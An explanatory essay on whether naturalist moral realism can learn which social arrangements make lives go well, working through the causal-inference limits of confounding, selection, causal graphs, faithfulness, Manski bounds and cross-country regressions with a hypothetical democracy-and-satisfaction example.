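# Can We Learn Which Social Arrangements Make Lives Go Well? The Limits of Causal Inference

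## Why an ethics based on human well-being needs causal knowledge of societies

Many people think democracy is a good form of government, often on the grounds that people live better under it. This is a claim about cause and effect. It compares how the citizens of a democracy fare with how they would have fared under another government, and nobody can observe the latter. Historians and social scientists instead have records of countries that held elections and countries that did not, or of one country before and after it introduced them. Causal inference is the study of when and how we can learn from such records what causes what.

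Naturalist moral realism, a family of views in moral philosophy, rejects the division of labour in which economists and political scientists study whether elections lengthen lives or make people more content, while moral philosophers ask whether democracy is good. It holds that there are moral facts and that they are natural facts, open to the same kind of inquiry as other facts about the world. It is realist because it holds that moral facts do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes: if slavery is wrong, it was wrong when most people approved of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), calling moral facts natural usually means that they are the kind of facts we can learn about through scientific methods. The entry adds that philosophers agree on little beyond this, since they also dispute which methods count as scientific.

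G. E. Moore set out the view as a distinct doctrine in *Principia Ethica* in 1903 in order to attack it, and his attack shaped moral philosophy for most of the century. From the 1980s philosophers found new ways to defend the view, and it is now among the most popular positions on what moral claims are about. Several of its defenders tie moral facts to flourishing, which means a person's life going well for that person. Researchers can't measure flourishing directly, so they use proxies such as life satisfaction, health or income.

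### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Cornell philosopher Richard Boyd developed a version of naturalist moral realism that relies heavily on the history of societies. Boyd (1988) called it homeostatic consequentialism in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge actions and policies by their effects. Homeostasis is the biological term for the way a body keeps its temperature steady, and Boyd borrowed it, partly as a metaphor, to describe how human goods sustain one another.

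In Boyd's theory, human goods are the things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are physical or medical, and others are psychological or social. Boyd thought the psychological and social needs probably include love and friendship, cooperation with other people, control over one's own life, artistic and intellectual expression, and physical recreation.

These goods tend to occur together, partly because each, in moderation, supports the others. People who trust one another cooperate more easily, for example, and cooperation gives them occasions for friendship. Certain psychological and social mechanisms also keep the goods together. Boyd named several likely ones: attitudes of mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs and rules of courtesy, and ready access to education and information. He meant that the goods cluster socially, so that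 meeting one person's needs tends to help other people meet theirs. This is a much stronger claim than that a healthy person is more likely to have friends.

The cluster, which includes both the goods and the mechanisms that unite them, then defines moral goodness. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to bring about these goods or to develop and sustain the mechanisms. Democracy may therefore be good because of what it does for people, and if it is one of the mechanisms, it is also part of what moral goodness consists in.

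Finally, Boyd explained how a cluster could guide choices when goods conflict. He compared moral practice with car design. Improving a car's economy, performance, comfort or durability can make the others worse, so a good engineer balances them, but engineers also invent things that improve all of them at once. Similarly, a good political reform can strike a better balance between, say, security and personal freedom, or it can improve institutions so that people give up less of one to get the other.

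The model for this kind of definition comes from biology. No single trait makes an animal a member of its species. Members share most of a set of traits, and interbreeding keeps the set together. When a new species is splitting off from an old one, some animals do not clearly belong to either. Goodness, on this account, also has unclear boundaries, so some moral questions have no determinate answer even for someone who knows all the facts. Nor can anyone find out what goodness is by reflecting on the word, just as chemists had to discover that water is H2O. Boyd considers it a difficult empirical question which needs people have, and he leaves it to psychology and social theory to find out which mechanisms unite the goods and how they work. In this theory, the claim that political democracy holds human goods together is a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

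### History as a set of experiments

Critics of moral realism had long asked what could provide evidence in ethics, as observation does in science. Boyd answered that observation provides it in ethics too. If goodness is a natural property of the sort that historians and psychologists study, people learn about it by observing how they and others fare. Some of this observation relies on sympathy and trained judgement, as it does elsewhere in the human sciences.

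Watching individuals would tell us little about institutions, so Boyd turned to history for those. He held that much moral knowledge is experimental, and that the experiments are "naturally" occurring political and social ones. People can run them only when conditions allow, and can interpret them only with the moral understanding they already have. He thought, for example, that people could explore their need for art only once some societies had produced classes with the leisure to make and enjoy it. Without the first limited democracies, nobody would have understood what democracy does for the human good, and people could see how deep the moral peculiarity of slavery went only after learning from those democracies. In his view, people began to get the data for judging what egalitarian practices contribute to that good only with the first socialist societies.

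He wrote this in 1982, when the Soviet Union still existed, and his last example is an experiment only in a loose sense. In a laboratory, the researcher decides who gets the treatment and changes one thing at a time. The socialist states of the twentieth century introduced more equal incomes along with central planning and one-party rule, often after a war or a revolution. A historian who finds that their people fared badly, or well, still has to work out which of these was responsible. Boyd himself called such experiments "messy" and added that class interests distort how people interpret them. His example was research on intelligence, where he thought class interests had determined the content of much of the literature.

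He also acknowledged that his defence of moral realism depends on optimistic empirical claims about the unity of human goods and the possibility of reliable knowledge in the human sciences, and he believed that any plausible defence of a naturalist realism would need similar optimism. The doubts a statistician might raise about a study of democracy and health are therefore also doubts about an assumption the moral theory depends on.

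### From moral knowledge to causal knowledge

Stripped of its biology, the argument that connects ethics with causal inference is short:

1. A social arrangement (an institution, policy or shared practice under which a group lives) is good to the extent that it fosters human flourishing, including by sustaining the conditions on which flourishing depends.
2. Whether an arrangement fosters flourishing is a matter of what it causes: how people fare under it, compared with how they would fare without it.
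3. So what anyone knows about the goodness of an arrangement is only as good as what they know about its effects.

One objection is that people know some moral truths without doing any social science. Someone who sees a gang set fire to a cat knows at once that it is wrong. David Copp, a naturalist whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes, replies that most people can recognise a dollar bill at a glance, although hardly anyone could state in economic terms what makes a piece of paper a dollar bill. The theory matters for foundational questions, such as whether to tie the currency to gold. The reply seems right for the cat, whose suffering is in plain view. But no one can see the effects of an electoral system or a marriage law at a glance, because they spread over millions of people and several generations.

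A subtler worry is that democracy may do some good in itself, apart from anything it causes. If people need control over their own lives, having a vote might partly meet that need because a vote is a share of control. This weakens the second premise a little, but the moral claim still depends on evidence about whether people have such a need, how strong it is and whether one vote among millions satisfies it.

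Other naturalists keep the outline of the argument but change its first premise. Isserow (2023), in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, describes a common approach in which the naturalist starts with what morality does in human life, such as making flourishing societies possible or stabilising cooperation, and then identifies moral facts by reference to that function. For Copp, a moral standard is justified, roughly, if its currency in a society would best contribute to that society's ability to meet its needs, including physical continuity, internal harmony and peaceful relations with its neighbours. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser focus on cooperation and the practices that support it. Peter Railton appealed to a feedback process in which unmet interests lead norms to change. All these accounts involve causal relations, so each still needs the second premise. Isserow calls it an "open empirical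 question" which moral code best promotes flourishing or cooperation.

That openness means that if the evidence showed some autocracy served its people's flourishing better than any democracy they could realistically have, a naturalist of this kind would have to call the autocracy the better arrangement for them. Critics say the method allows moral truths that conflict strikingly with what nearly everyone believes, for instance about treating people inhumanely because of their skin colour. Isserow thinks naturalists can rule out perverse moral codes on principled grounds, with help from psychology, ethnography and evolutionary theory. If she is right, the argument depends even more on empirical findings.

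A non-naturalist rejects the first premise as an account of what goodness is. Moore, the standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, observed that someone can know that an activity is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. He concluded that goodness is not the same property as pleasantness or any other natural property. The usual reply is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. If that reply fails, much of the argument for needing causal knowledge still applies to some non-naturalists. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that reason alone shows that each of us ought to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* explains, a philosopher who knows a fundamental principle without evidence still has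 to combine it with empirical facts to judge a particular case. A follower of Sidgwick therefore needs to know what democracy does to people as much as Boyd did, though she denies that the findings could teach her what goodness is.

Followers of Immanuel Kant reject an earlier step in the argument. They think breaking a promise is wrong because of what the promise-breaker wills, whatever happens afterwards. Similarly, two people may agree that the death penalty deters nobody and still disagree about it, because one thinks it fits certain crimes. Boyd claimed that, to a very good approximation, moral disagreements about actual cases result from disagreements about non-moral facts, including facts about human nature and whether gods exist. The death penalty dispute looks like a counterexample, though he could reply that the two people disagree about other facts, perhaps religious ones, that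 neither has mentioned.

James Lenman, a philosopher sympathetic to the idea that people construct morality, raised a harder problem in *Science, Ethics and Observation* (2013). He granted that once we have settled what goodness is, the remaining questions are empirical, and studying them would look much like economics or medicine. Boyd wanted to support his account of goodness by the success of moral inquiry, as the success of physics supports belief in electrons, but Lenman questioned what would count as success. He imagined inviting Plato to tea and showing him the modern world. Aeroplanes would impress Plato, who would need no mechanics to see that flying is hard, but the spread of democracy would appal him. Anyone who counts this spread as progress already holds the moral view that the progress was meant to support.

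This seriously weakens the hope that history alone could confirm what goodness is, but it does less to weaken the link between moral and causal knowledge. Part of Plato's case against democracy was a prediction that it decays into tyranny, and the last two centuries provide evidence about that prediction whatever one values. Part of his disagreement with defenders of democracy would remain however much data he saw about the effects of elections.

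### Why the question matters for AI

People who build AI systems have a practical reason to care about this. A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and on people's ratings of its answers, so it learns human moral opinions, including the mistaken ones. A model trained to agree with Aristotle would approve of slavery. If naturalist moral realism is true, a system could in principle find out what social arrangements do to people and draw its moral conclusions from that, without having to copy anyone's opinion.

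Boyd did not discuss AI, but he allowed for non-human systems that understand moral facts. He argued that normal human beings find out how well others are doing largely through sympathy, by imagining themselves in the others' place, but he saw no reason why every thinking system must work this way. One might assess moral facts without any sympathy by applying a powerful theory of human psychology, as he suspected some con artists already do. He also said that a non-human system could understand the facts about goodness and be entirely indifferent to them in choosing how to act. So even if AI builders made a system that fully understood these facts, they would still have the separate problem of getting it to care.

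The factual questions are hard enough. A system that reads every published study inherits any bias the studies share, such as the class bias that worried Boyd, and the societies studied changed their arrangements without a control group. Three difficulties affect nearly all evidence of this kind, and the case of democracy illustrates them.

- **Confounding.** Something else may affect both which arrangement a society has and how its people fare, as wealth would if rich countries were likelier both to become democracies and to have healthy citizens.
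- **Selection.** Who comes under an arrangement, or who gets observed under it, may depend on how people fare, as when the most miserable subjects of a regime emigrate before anyone surveys them.
- **Non-stationarity.** The causal relations may themselves change over time, so that what the vote did for people in 1850 need not be what it does for them now.

In Boyd's theory, goodness itself can change over time, a complication that most social science does not face. In an addendum to the paper he proposed that the cluster of properties that defines goodness is a historical thing, like a species, and can change while remaining the same cluster. He also described a possibility he considered pessimistic, in which human goods do not form a single stable cluster. There might instead be two or more stable ways of life, each of which badly neglects some goods, and each community would raise its members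 to feel most strongly the needs that its own morality favours. He conceded that moral realism in the ordinary sense would then be false. Whether human goods are like this is a question about human nature and societies. If they are, it would also be harder to measure the effect of democracy on flourishing. People who grow up with elections may come to need a say in government more than people who grow up without them, so a survey that found both groups content would not show which has the better arrangement.

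## What a dataset can and cannot settle about causes

Boyd wanted to learn about institutions from the experiments that history provides. More than a century earlier, John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that history provides no experiments good enough for this. Mill was a utilitarian who cared a great deal about which institutions make people happy, and he believed that societies obey causal laws. He attacked a common kind of argument, for example that England had tariffs and flourished, so tariffs make nations rich.

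The best experimental method Mill knew was the method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one, so that any difference in outcome must be due to that respect. Chemists can prepare such cases, but to study tariffs this way one would need two nations with the same natural advantages, habits, opinions and laws, only one of which protected its industries. Mill thought it "manifestly absurd" to expect to find such a pair. He then argued that the pair could not exist, because laws have causes too, and two nations alike in everything else would also have the same tariffs. If their tariffs differ, their interests or opinions must have differed beforehand, and those earlier differences may affect their wealth in more ways than anyone could list.

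This last step proves a little less than Mill thought. A difference between two nations' laws must have some cause, but that cause might have nothing to do with wealth. For example, a minister might die a week before a vote, or an evenly split parliament might leave the decision to its speaker. Researchers who study natural experiments look for accidents like these, but such accidents are rare, and Mill's argument describes the ordinary case well.

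Mill thought the other experimental methods did no better. Someone might find several prosperous nations that have nothing in common except their tariffs. This would show that tariffs made them prosperous only if prosperity had a single cause, and he held that it has countless causes, none of them sufficient alone. He thought even the power to run experiments on nations would help little, because some important circumstance would change before anyone saw the result.

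### What a causal effect is

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) set out what is now the standard definition of a causal effect, which he credited mainly to his colleague Donald Rubin. Applied to democracy, the definition gives every country two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the life satisfaction its people would have if it were a democracy, and Y(0) is the life satisfaction they would have if it were not. The effect of democracy on that country is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, a limit Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also noted that Mill had come close to the same definition. Mill imagined two countries alike in all respects but one, whereas this definition compares one country with itself.

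Holland described two ways round the problem. One is to assume that some cases are interchangeable. If I flick a switch and the light comes on, I conclude that the switch did it because I assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Laboratory scientists make such assumptions all the time, and often safely. For countries, we would have to assume either that two of them are interchangeable, as in Mill's absurd pair, or that a country would have kept faring as it did thirty years ago if its regime had not changed.

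The other way is to give up on individual cases and ask about the average. The average effect is the average of Y(1) over all countries minus the average of Y(0), and different countries can provide information about each. If a lottery assigned regimes, the democracies would be a fair sample of how all countries fare under democracy, and the remaining countries a fair sample of how all of them fare without it. When there is no lottery, the comparison goes wrong in a way that Holland wrote out as a sum:

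observed difference = effect of democracy + head start

The head start is how much better the democracies would have fared than the other countries if no country had been a democracy. Holland gave the sum for the case where the effect is the same everywhere. If the effect varies, the first term is the average effect on the countries that became democracies.

A study has to specify its estimand, the quantity it aims to estimate. "The effect of democracy" is too vague to estimate. It could mean the effect of elections compared with military rule or with monarchy, on all countries or only on those that adopted elections, after five years or after fifty. These quantities can differ in size and even in sign, so two competent researchers may report different effects without disagreeing about any fact.

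### One table, two histories

In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, half are rich and half are poor, and a country's average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, depends only on which group it is in.

| | Democracies | Other countries | Mean life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 40 | 10 | 7 |
| Poor | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Mean life satisfaction | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

People in the democracies are 1.2 points more satisfied. At least two histories could have produced the table.

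In one possible history, some countries first grew rich for reasons unrelated to politics, perhaps because they had coal or good harbours. Rich countries were then more likely to become democracies, and 40 of the 50 did, compared with 10 of the 50 poor ones. People in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives, and democracy has no effect on satisfaction. Democracies have higher average satisfaction only because most of them were already rich.

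In a history where democracy came first, chance decided which 50 countries got elections. Of these, 40 grew rich, compared with 10 of the other 50. Democracy therefore raised a country's chance of being rich from 20% to 80%. Since wealth adds two points, democracy's effect is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points.

Both histories fit the table exactly. If half the countries had followed one history and half the other, in the same proportions, the table would still be the same and the average effect would be 0.6. But reform would have very different effects in the two histories. In the wealth-first history, introducing elections everywhere would leave 50 countries rich and the mean at 6.0. In the democracy-first history, it would bring the number of rich countries to 80 and raise the mean to 6.6, while abolishing elections everywhere would lower the mean to 5.4.

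Many researchers would control for wealth, comparing democracies only with countries that are equally rich. Rich democracies and rich autocracies both score 7, and the poor ones both score 5, so the difference vanishes. In the wealth-first history, zero is the right answer, because wealth is a confounder. In the democracy-first history, wealth is a mediator, and controlling for it removes the benefit democracy produced by making countries richer. The resulting zero would still correctly answer another question, whether democracy does any good apart from making countries richer. The choice of controls therefore partly determines the estimand, and nobody can make that choice from the table alone.

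Identification means showing that the data would determine the value of the estimand, under stated assumptions, if the sample were unlimited. If a lottery assigned regimes, the table identifies an average effect of 1.2. If wealth came first and nothing else affects both regime and satisfaction, it identifies an effect of 0. Without an assumption of this kind, the table does not identify the effect, and neither would a table of 100,000 countries in the same proportions. Estimation comes afterwards and means calculating a number from a limited sample. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) built *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, a test for AI systems, around this distinction. They think most of the intellectual work in applied research goes into identification, and that estimation is largely technical.

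### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows the assumptions. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The wealth-first graph has arrows from wealth to democracy and from wealth to satisfaction. The democracy-first graph has arrows from democracy to wealth and from wealth to satisfaction.

The Markov assumption connects a graph with data. Under this assumption, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is statistically independent of everything it does not affect. Both graphs then imply the pattern in the table, where democracy and satisfaction go together overall, but knowing the regime does not help predict satisfaction among equally rich countries. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and no test of independence can distinguish between its members. This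 class has a third member, in which satisfied people make their countries rich and wealth makes countries democratic.

A researcher can still rule out some graphs without an experiment. If democracy and satisfaction were separate causes of wealth with no other connection, they would be unrelated across the 100 countries, but the means of 6.6 and 5.4 show that they are related. Sometimes data on an additional variable rule out all but one graph.

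Oil might help distinguish the two histories. Suppose that finding oil makes countries richer. In the wealth-first history, that wealth brings democracy, so oil countries should be democracies more often than others. In the democracy-first history, oil and democracy are separate causes of wealth, so oil countries should be no more democratic than the rest. Finding that oil and democracy are unrelated would therefore be some evidence for the democracy-first history.

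### What causal discovery programs assume

Programs for causal discovery apply this kind of reasoning to many variables at once. They test which variables are independent, both on their own and given other variables, and keep the causal graphs that fit the results. They need assumptions beyond the Markov assumption, and the simplest programs make two. One is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning that the dataset includes every variable that affects two or more of the others. More cautious programs drop this assumption, so they return "no conclusion" more often.

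The other assumption, faithfulness, is that variables are independent only because of how the arrows run, never because two influences cancel out. Suppose oil money also pays for a ruler's police. Oil then encourages democracy by making the country richer and discourages it by making the ruler stronger. If these influences cancel out, oil and democracy will be unrelated in the wealth-first history too, and the program will draw the arrow between democracy and wealth the wrong way round.

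Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be a freak coincidence. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) showed that this reply helps less than one would expect, even if it is true. In one of its examples, smoking raises later disease with a strength of 0.72, while an unmeasured factor raises smoking with a strength of 0.9 and lowers disease with a strength of 0.8. Since 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72, smoking and disease are uncorrelated although smoking does a great deal of harm. If one of these numbers changes slightly, the cancellation is no longer exact and faithfulness holds, but the correlation may be too small to detect in any sample of realistic size.

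Whatever the truth is, some methods are almost sure to avoid a wrong answer once the sample is large enough. A researcher with a real dataset wants a stronger guarantee, called uniform consistency, that a sample size fixed in advance will keep the risk of a serious error low whatever the truth is. Robins and colleagues proved more generally that no method has this guarantee if hidden common causes are possible, even under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions. The sample size needed depends on the facts the researcher is trying to discover. If the order of events is unknown, as with wealth and democracy in the table, no method has the guarantee even when there are no hidden common causes.

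The implications for practical research have been called controversial. As samples grow, the cases that could still mislead a test become rarer. They matter less and less to someone who starts out thinking that many strengths of influence are possible, without singling out the ones that cancel. This reassures me more about a study of a million patients than about a study of countries. With 100 countries, the usual 5% test can't distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.2 from zero, so near-cancellations could hide plenty of large effects.

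Stronger assumptions restore the guarantee. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2012) proposed one version in which every dependence that the graph implies has at least some minimum strength. A weaker version assumes only that a small correlation indicates a small direct effect, and a program that relies on it must return "no conclusion" whenever certain links are too weak. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the $k$-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) explores ways to weaken the stronger assumption while keeping the guarantee. Zhang and Spirtes observe that social scientists already rely on something similar when they delete variables with insignificant coefficients and interpret the rest causally. But no research on societies shows that influences within them rarely offset one another, and policies commonly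 do some good and some harm.

### Bounds without assumptions

Someone who accepts none of these assumptions can still learn something from the table. Charles Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) shows how to do this by replacing every unobserved outcome with the worst value the scale allows and then with the best. The blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) sets out the method step by step. For the 100 countries, it goes as follows.

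1. If all 100 were democracies, the 50 actual democracies would contribute 0.5 × 6.6 = 3.3 to the average. The other 50 could contribute anything from 0.5 × 0 = 0 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The average of Y(1) therefore lies between 3.3 and 8.3.
2. If none were democracies, the 50 countries without elections would contribute 0.5 × 5.4 = 2.7, and the democracies again anything from 0 to 5. The average of Y(0) lies between 2.7 and 7.7.
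3. The effect is smallest when the first average is as low as possible and the second as high as possible: 3.3 − 7.7 = −4.4. It is largest in the opposite case: 8.3 − 2.7 = 5.6.

Before seeing any data, we knew only that the effect lies between −10 and 10. The data in the table halve that range, but it still includes zero, as bounds of this kind always do. More countries of the same kind cannot narrow it, because each one adds an unseen outcome along with a seen one. The teaching page *Partial Identification* shows this in a simulation where the bounds stay 1.0 wide as the number of cases grows from 100 to 5,000.

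The width is easy to confuse with a margin of error, which reflects chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. A researcher with a very large sample could report an effect of 1.20 with a margin of 0.01 and still be wrong by more than a point.

### Who remains to answer the survey

A country's mean life satisfaction can rise without anyone becoming more satisfied, because surveys reach only the people who still live there. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 people score 6 and the other 20 score 3, so the mean is (80 × 6 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 5.4. When the 20 unhappy people emigrate, the mean rises to 6.0. If a new government took office in between, a before-and-after comparison would make it look responsible for a 0.6-point improvement. If the emigrants still score 3 in a country where the mean was below 3, that country's mean rises too.

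Manski's method applies here too. A researcher who knows that 20 people left, but not how they feel, can say that the mean for all 100 lies between 4.8 (if every emigrant scored 0) and 6.8 (if every one scored 10). Finding and surveying the emigrants would replace this range with a single figure, but interviewing the remaining 80 again would not narrow it.

Death, like emigration, removes people from a dataset, and the dead cannot be interviewed later. A famine that kills the poorest people in a country can raise the country's average income. Studies of past societies constantly face this problem, because people who died young or could not write left fewer records of how their lives went.

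### Other conditions that societies strain

The definition of an effect as Y(1) − Y(0) assumes that how one country fares does not depend on the regimes of the others, which statisticians call no interference. Countries trade with one another, go to war and take in one another's refugees, and a neighbour's elections may frighten a ruler into making concessions. If every country's outcome could depend on every other country's regime, each of the 100 would have 2¹⁰⁰ potential outcomes instead of two. Researchers can relax the assumption by supposing, for example, that only neighbours' regimes matter, but then they have to know which countries count as neighbours.

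Another condition is overlap, which means that every relevant kind of country must include both democracies and non-democracies. The table barely meets this condition, with 10 poor democracies and 10 rich autocracies. If all the rich countries had been democracies and all the poor ones autocracies, there would have been no democracies and autocracies of equal wealth to compare. Overlap becomes harder to achieve as researchers account for more characteristics. Seven yes-or-no characteristics, such as having a coast or a colonial past, make 128 possible combinations, which is more than there are countries. Matching on everything that might matter would again require Mill's absurd pair. Robins and colleagues make a related point about larger studies. Even researchers who had measured every confounder would lack uniform guarantees if the confounders took very many values, unless they knew something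 in advance about how the confounders work.

A large number of countries can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Regimes often change in waves, as when an empire breaks up and its former members adopt similar constitutions in the same few years. Suppose chance did assign the regimes, so that 1.2 is a fair estimate of the effect. If the 100 countries are independent, the margin of error is about 0.3 points either way. Now suppose they form ten blocs of ten, and the countries in each bloc share the same regime, wealth and satisfaction. Four of the five democratic blocs are rich, as is one of the other five. The table is unchanged, but there are only ten independent cases, and the margin of error is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the estimated effect. More blocs would reduce this uncertainty, but history has produced a limited number of them.

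### How to narrow the answer

Robins and colleagues suggested several responses to their own negative result, including sensitivity analysis, which works out how far a conclusion depends on hidden confounding. Holland's sum makes this simple for the table, because the observed difference of 1.2 is the effect plus the head start. If the countries that became democracies had no head start, the effect is 1.2. If their head start was 0.6, the effect is 0.6, and if it was 1.2, there is no effect. If it was 2 points, democracy lowered satisfaction by 0.8 in the countries that adopted it. Democracy raised satisfaction in those countries only if their head start was less than 1.2.

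Historians can investigate that claim. Suppose they found that 25 of the 50 democracies had been rich before their first elections, compared with 10 of the 50 other countries. The shares of rich countries would then differ by 30 percentage points. Since wealth adds 2 points of satisfaction, the head start from wealth would be 0.6 points, and the effect would also be 0.6. This assumes that the poor countries would have stayed poor without elections and that wealth was the only advantage. A sceptic can dispute both assumptions, but the dispute is now about how large another advantage could have been.

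Weaker assumptions than these can still narrow Manski's bounds. Suppose every country's average would stay between 3 and 8 under either regime. Repeating the three steps with 3 and 8 in place of 0 and 10 gives bounds of −1.9 and 3.1. Alternatively, suppose the countries that became democracies would have fared at least as well as the others under either regime, because they were better placed to begin with. Then the effect is at most 1.2. If we also assume that democracy makes no country less satisfied, the effect lies between 0 and 1.2, and the wealth-first and democracy-first histories lie at the two ends of that range. That last assumption should make a naturalist uneasy, because whether democracy ever does harm is part of what the naturalist wanted to find out.

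An instrumental variable, which shifts the arrangement and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that shift, can also tighten the bounds. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares Manski's bounds for this case with an alternative approach that makes stronger assumptions.

Intervention is a more powerful remedy. Assigning an arrangement by lottery removes every arrow into it, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. Robins and colleagues note that this restores the uniform guarantee. Nobody will assign constitutions by lottery, but governments and researchers sometimes assign smaller arrangements that way.

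Even if a lottery assigned the regimes in the table, the results could not settle an ethically important question, whether democracy would make some countries worse off. Perhaps 60 of the 100 countries would be rich only as democracies, 20 would be rich under either regime, and 20 would be poor under either. Or perhaps 80 would be rich only as democracies and 20 only as non-democracies. In both cases, democracies have an 80% chance of being rich, other countries have a 20% chance, and the average effect is 1.2. But in the second case, introducing democracy everywhere would make 20 countries worse off by two points each. The experiment would produce the same results in both cases because it shows each country under only one regime.

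Knowledge of mechanisms can help where comparison fails. Mill rejected the experimental methods and recommended starting from the laws of human nature, working out what an institution would tend to do, and checking the conclusion against history. If elections help people because politicians who need votes build schools, then school building should rise after the first elections, and most where new voters want schools. Finding that the schools came first would be good reason to doubt this explanation, even if democracy and satisfaction are strongly correlated.

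Mill also believed that the combined effect of many social causes is exactly the sum of their separate effects, which is hard to accept because an election works differently in a country with a free press than in one without. A theory that is right about each mechanism may therefore still be wrong about their combined effect. Mechanisms also work against each other, so a researcher who knows that elections encourage both school building and wasteful spending before polling day still needs data to find out which matters more.

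### The analyst's mistakes and the data's limits

Analysts often learn less than their data would allow. They control for a mediator, treat 100 countries in ten blocs as 100 independent cases, or let their expectations decide the answer. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* that AI systems can also let expectations decide. They gave language models identical data on a fictional drink, changing only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, judged it healthy under the name HealthPlus and harmful under the name UltraSugar. In a test that Sawarni and colleagues built, a more recent model chose the right general strategy in 81% of cases but specified the whole research design correctly in only 38%. The data were good enough for a better analyst, human or artificial, to answer correctly.

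An analyst who doesn't choose between the wealth-first and democracy-first histories has made no mistake. From the table alone, we can conclude only that the average effect lies between −4.4 and 5.6. An analyst who reports 1.2 has assumed that regimes were assigned at random, and one who reports 0 has assumed that wealth came first. Either assumption might be reasonable, but it needs support from evidence outside the table. A more skilled analyst would have a better idea of what evidence to look for, such as the dates when these countries grew rich and first held elections. But if nobody recorded those dates, more skill wouldn't settle the question.

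## Comparing countries with one another

For most countries since 1960, international datasets record when competitive elections began or stopped, annual national income and, less completely, how satisfied people were. Social scientists use these records to study whether democracy, a large state or unequal incomes help or harm people.

Their simplest tool is the cross-country regression, which uses one observation per country. A researcher writes an equation such as

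satisfaction = a + b × democracy + c × wealth + error

and a computer finds the values of a, b and c that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Here b is the average difference in satisfaction between democracies and other countries of equal wealth. The method removes only those confounders that somebody has measured and put in the equation. If trust between strangers makes countries both democratic and content, and nobody has measured trust, part of its effect ends up in b.

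A panel regression follows each country over many years and can remove some confounders that nobody has measured. It gives each country its own constant, called a country fixed effect, and usually gives each year one too:

satisfaction = constant for the country + constant for the year + b × democracy + error

Suppose country A held its first free elections in 1990, and its mean satisfaction rose from 5.0 in the 1980s to 5.6 in the 1990s. Country B stayed an autocracy, and its mean rose from 7.0 to 7.4. Comparing the two in the 1990s makes democracy look harmful, since A scores 1.8 points lower. The panel regression compares changes instead. A gained 0.6 and B gained 0.4, so the estimated effect of democracy is +0.2. With two countries and two periods, this method is called difference-in-differences. Whatever stayed the same about A, such as its coastline or colonial past, affected both decades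 equally and cancels out. The constants for the years remove anything that affected all countries alike, such as a world recession.

The estimate is right only if A would also have gained 0.4 without elections, an assumption called parallel trends. If A also signed a peace treaty in 1990, the fixed effect can't separate the treaty's effect from that of the elections. The method also discards a lot of information. Sweden was a democracy throughout the period and Saudi Arabia never was, so neither shows directly what happens when a regime changes. A panel regression therefore provides little evidence about arrangements that rarely change.

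### Millions of growth regressions

Neither method determines which variables to include, and the choice can change the results. Economists learned this from studying economic growth, the outcome they have compared across countries most often. William Easterly's *Was Development Assistance a Mistake?* (2007) cites a count of 145 variables that at least one study had found to be significant for growth. These studies had around 100 degrees of freedom, meaning roughly 100 more observations than estimated coefficients.

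Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, tested whether such findings hold when the other variables in the equation change. They kept initial income, the investment rate, secondary school enrolment and population growth in every equation. They then added the variable under test and up to three more from a pool, trying every combination. A variable passed only if its coefficient kept the same sign and stayed clearly different from zero in every equation. Almost every published finding failed, but growth did have a robust correlation with the share of investment in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces in a year).

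Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought that one bad result among thousands was a poor reason to dismiss a variable. In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (1997), he took 62 variables from the literature and kept three of them in every regression. He tested each of the other 59 alongside every possible set of three from the remaining 58, which makes 30,856 regressions per variable. Under the strict test, which a variable fails if it has a single bad result, 58 of the 59 failed. The exception was the share of the population that follows Confucianism, which is zero in most countries and, as he noted, mainly identifies the fast-growing East Asian economies.

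He proposed looking at the whole spread of estimates instead, giving more weight to those from equations that fitted better. A variable passed if at least 95% of the weighted distribution lay on one side of zero, and 21 of the 59 variables passed. Among these, the rule of law, political rights and civil liberties were associated with faster growth, and wars and coups with slower growth.

Passing either test is weak evidence that a variable causes growth, because an unmeasured confounder could bias all 30,856 regressions in the same direction. Failing is also weak evidence that it doesn't, since Levine and Renelt held investment constant throughout, and an institution that speeds growth by encouraging investment would have tended to fail. Sala-i-Martin recognized that including investment changes what the coefficients mean, and planned one set of regressions without it and another with it.

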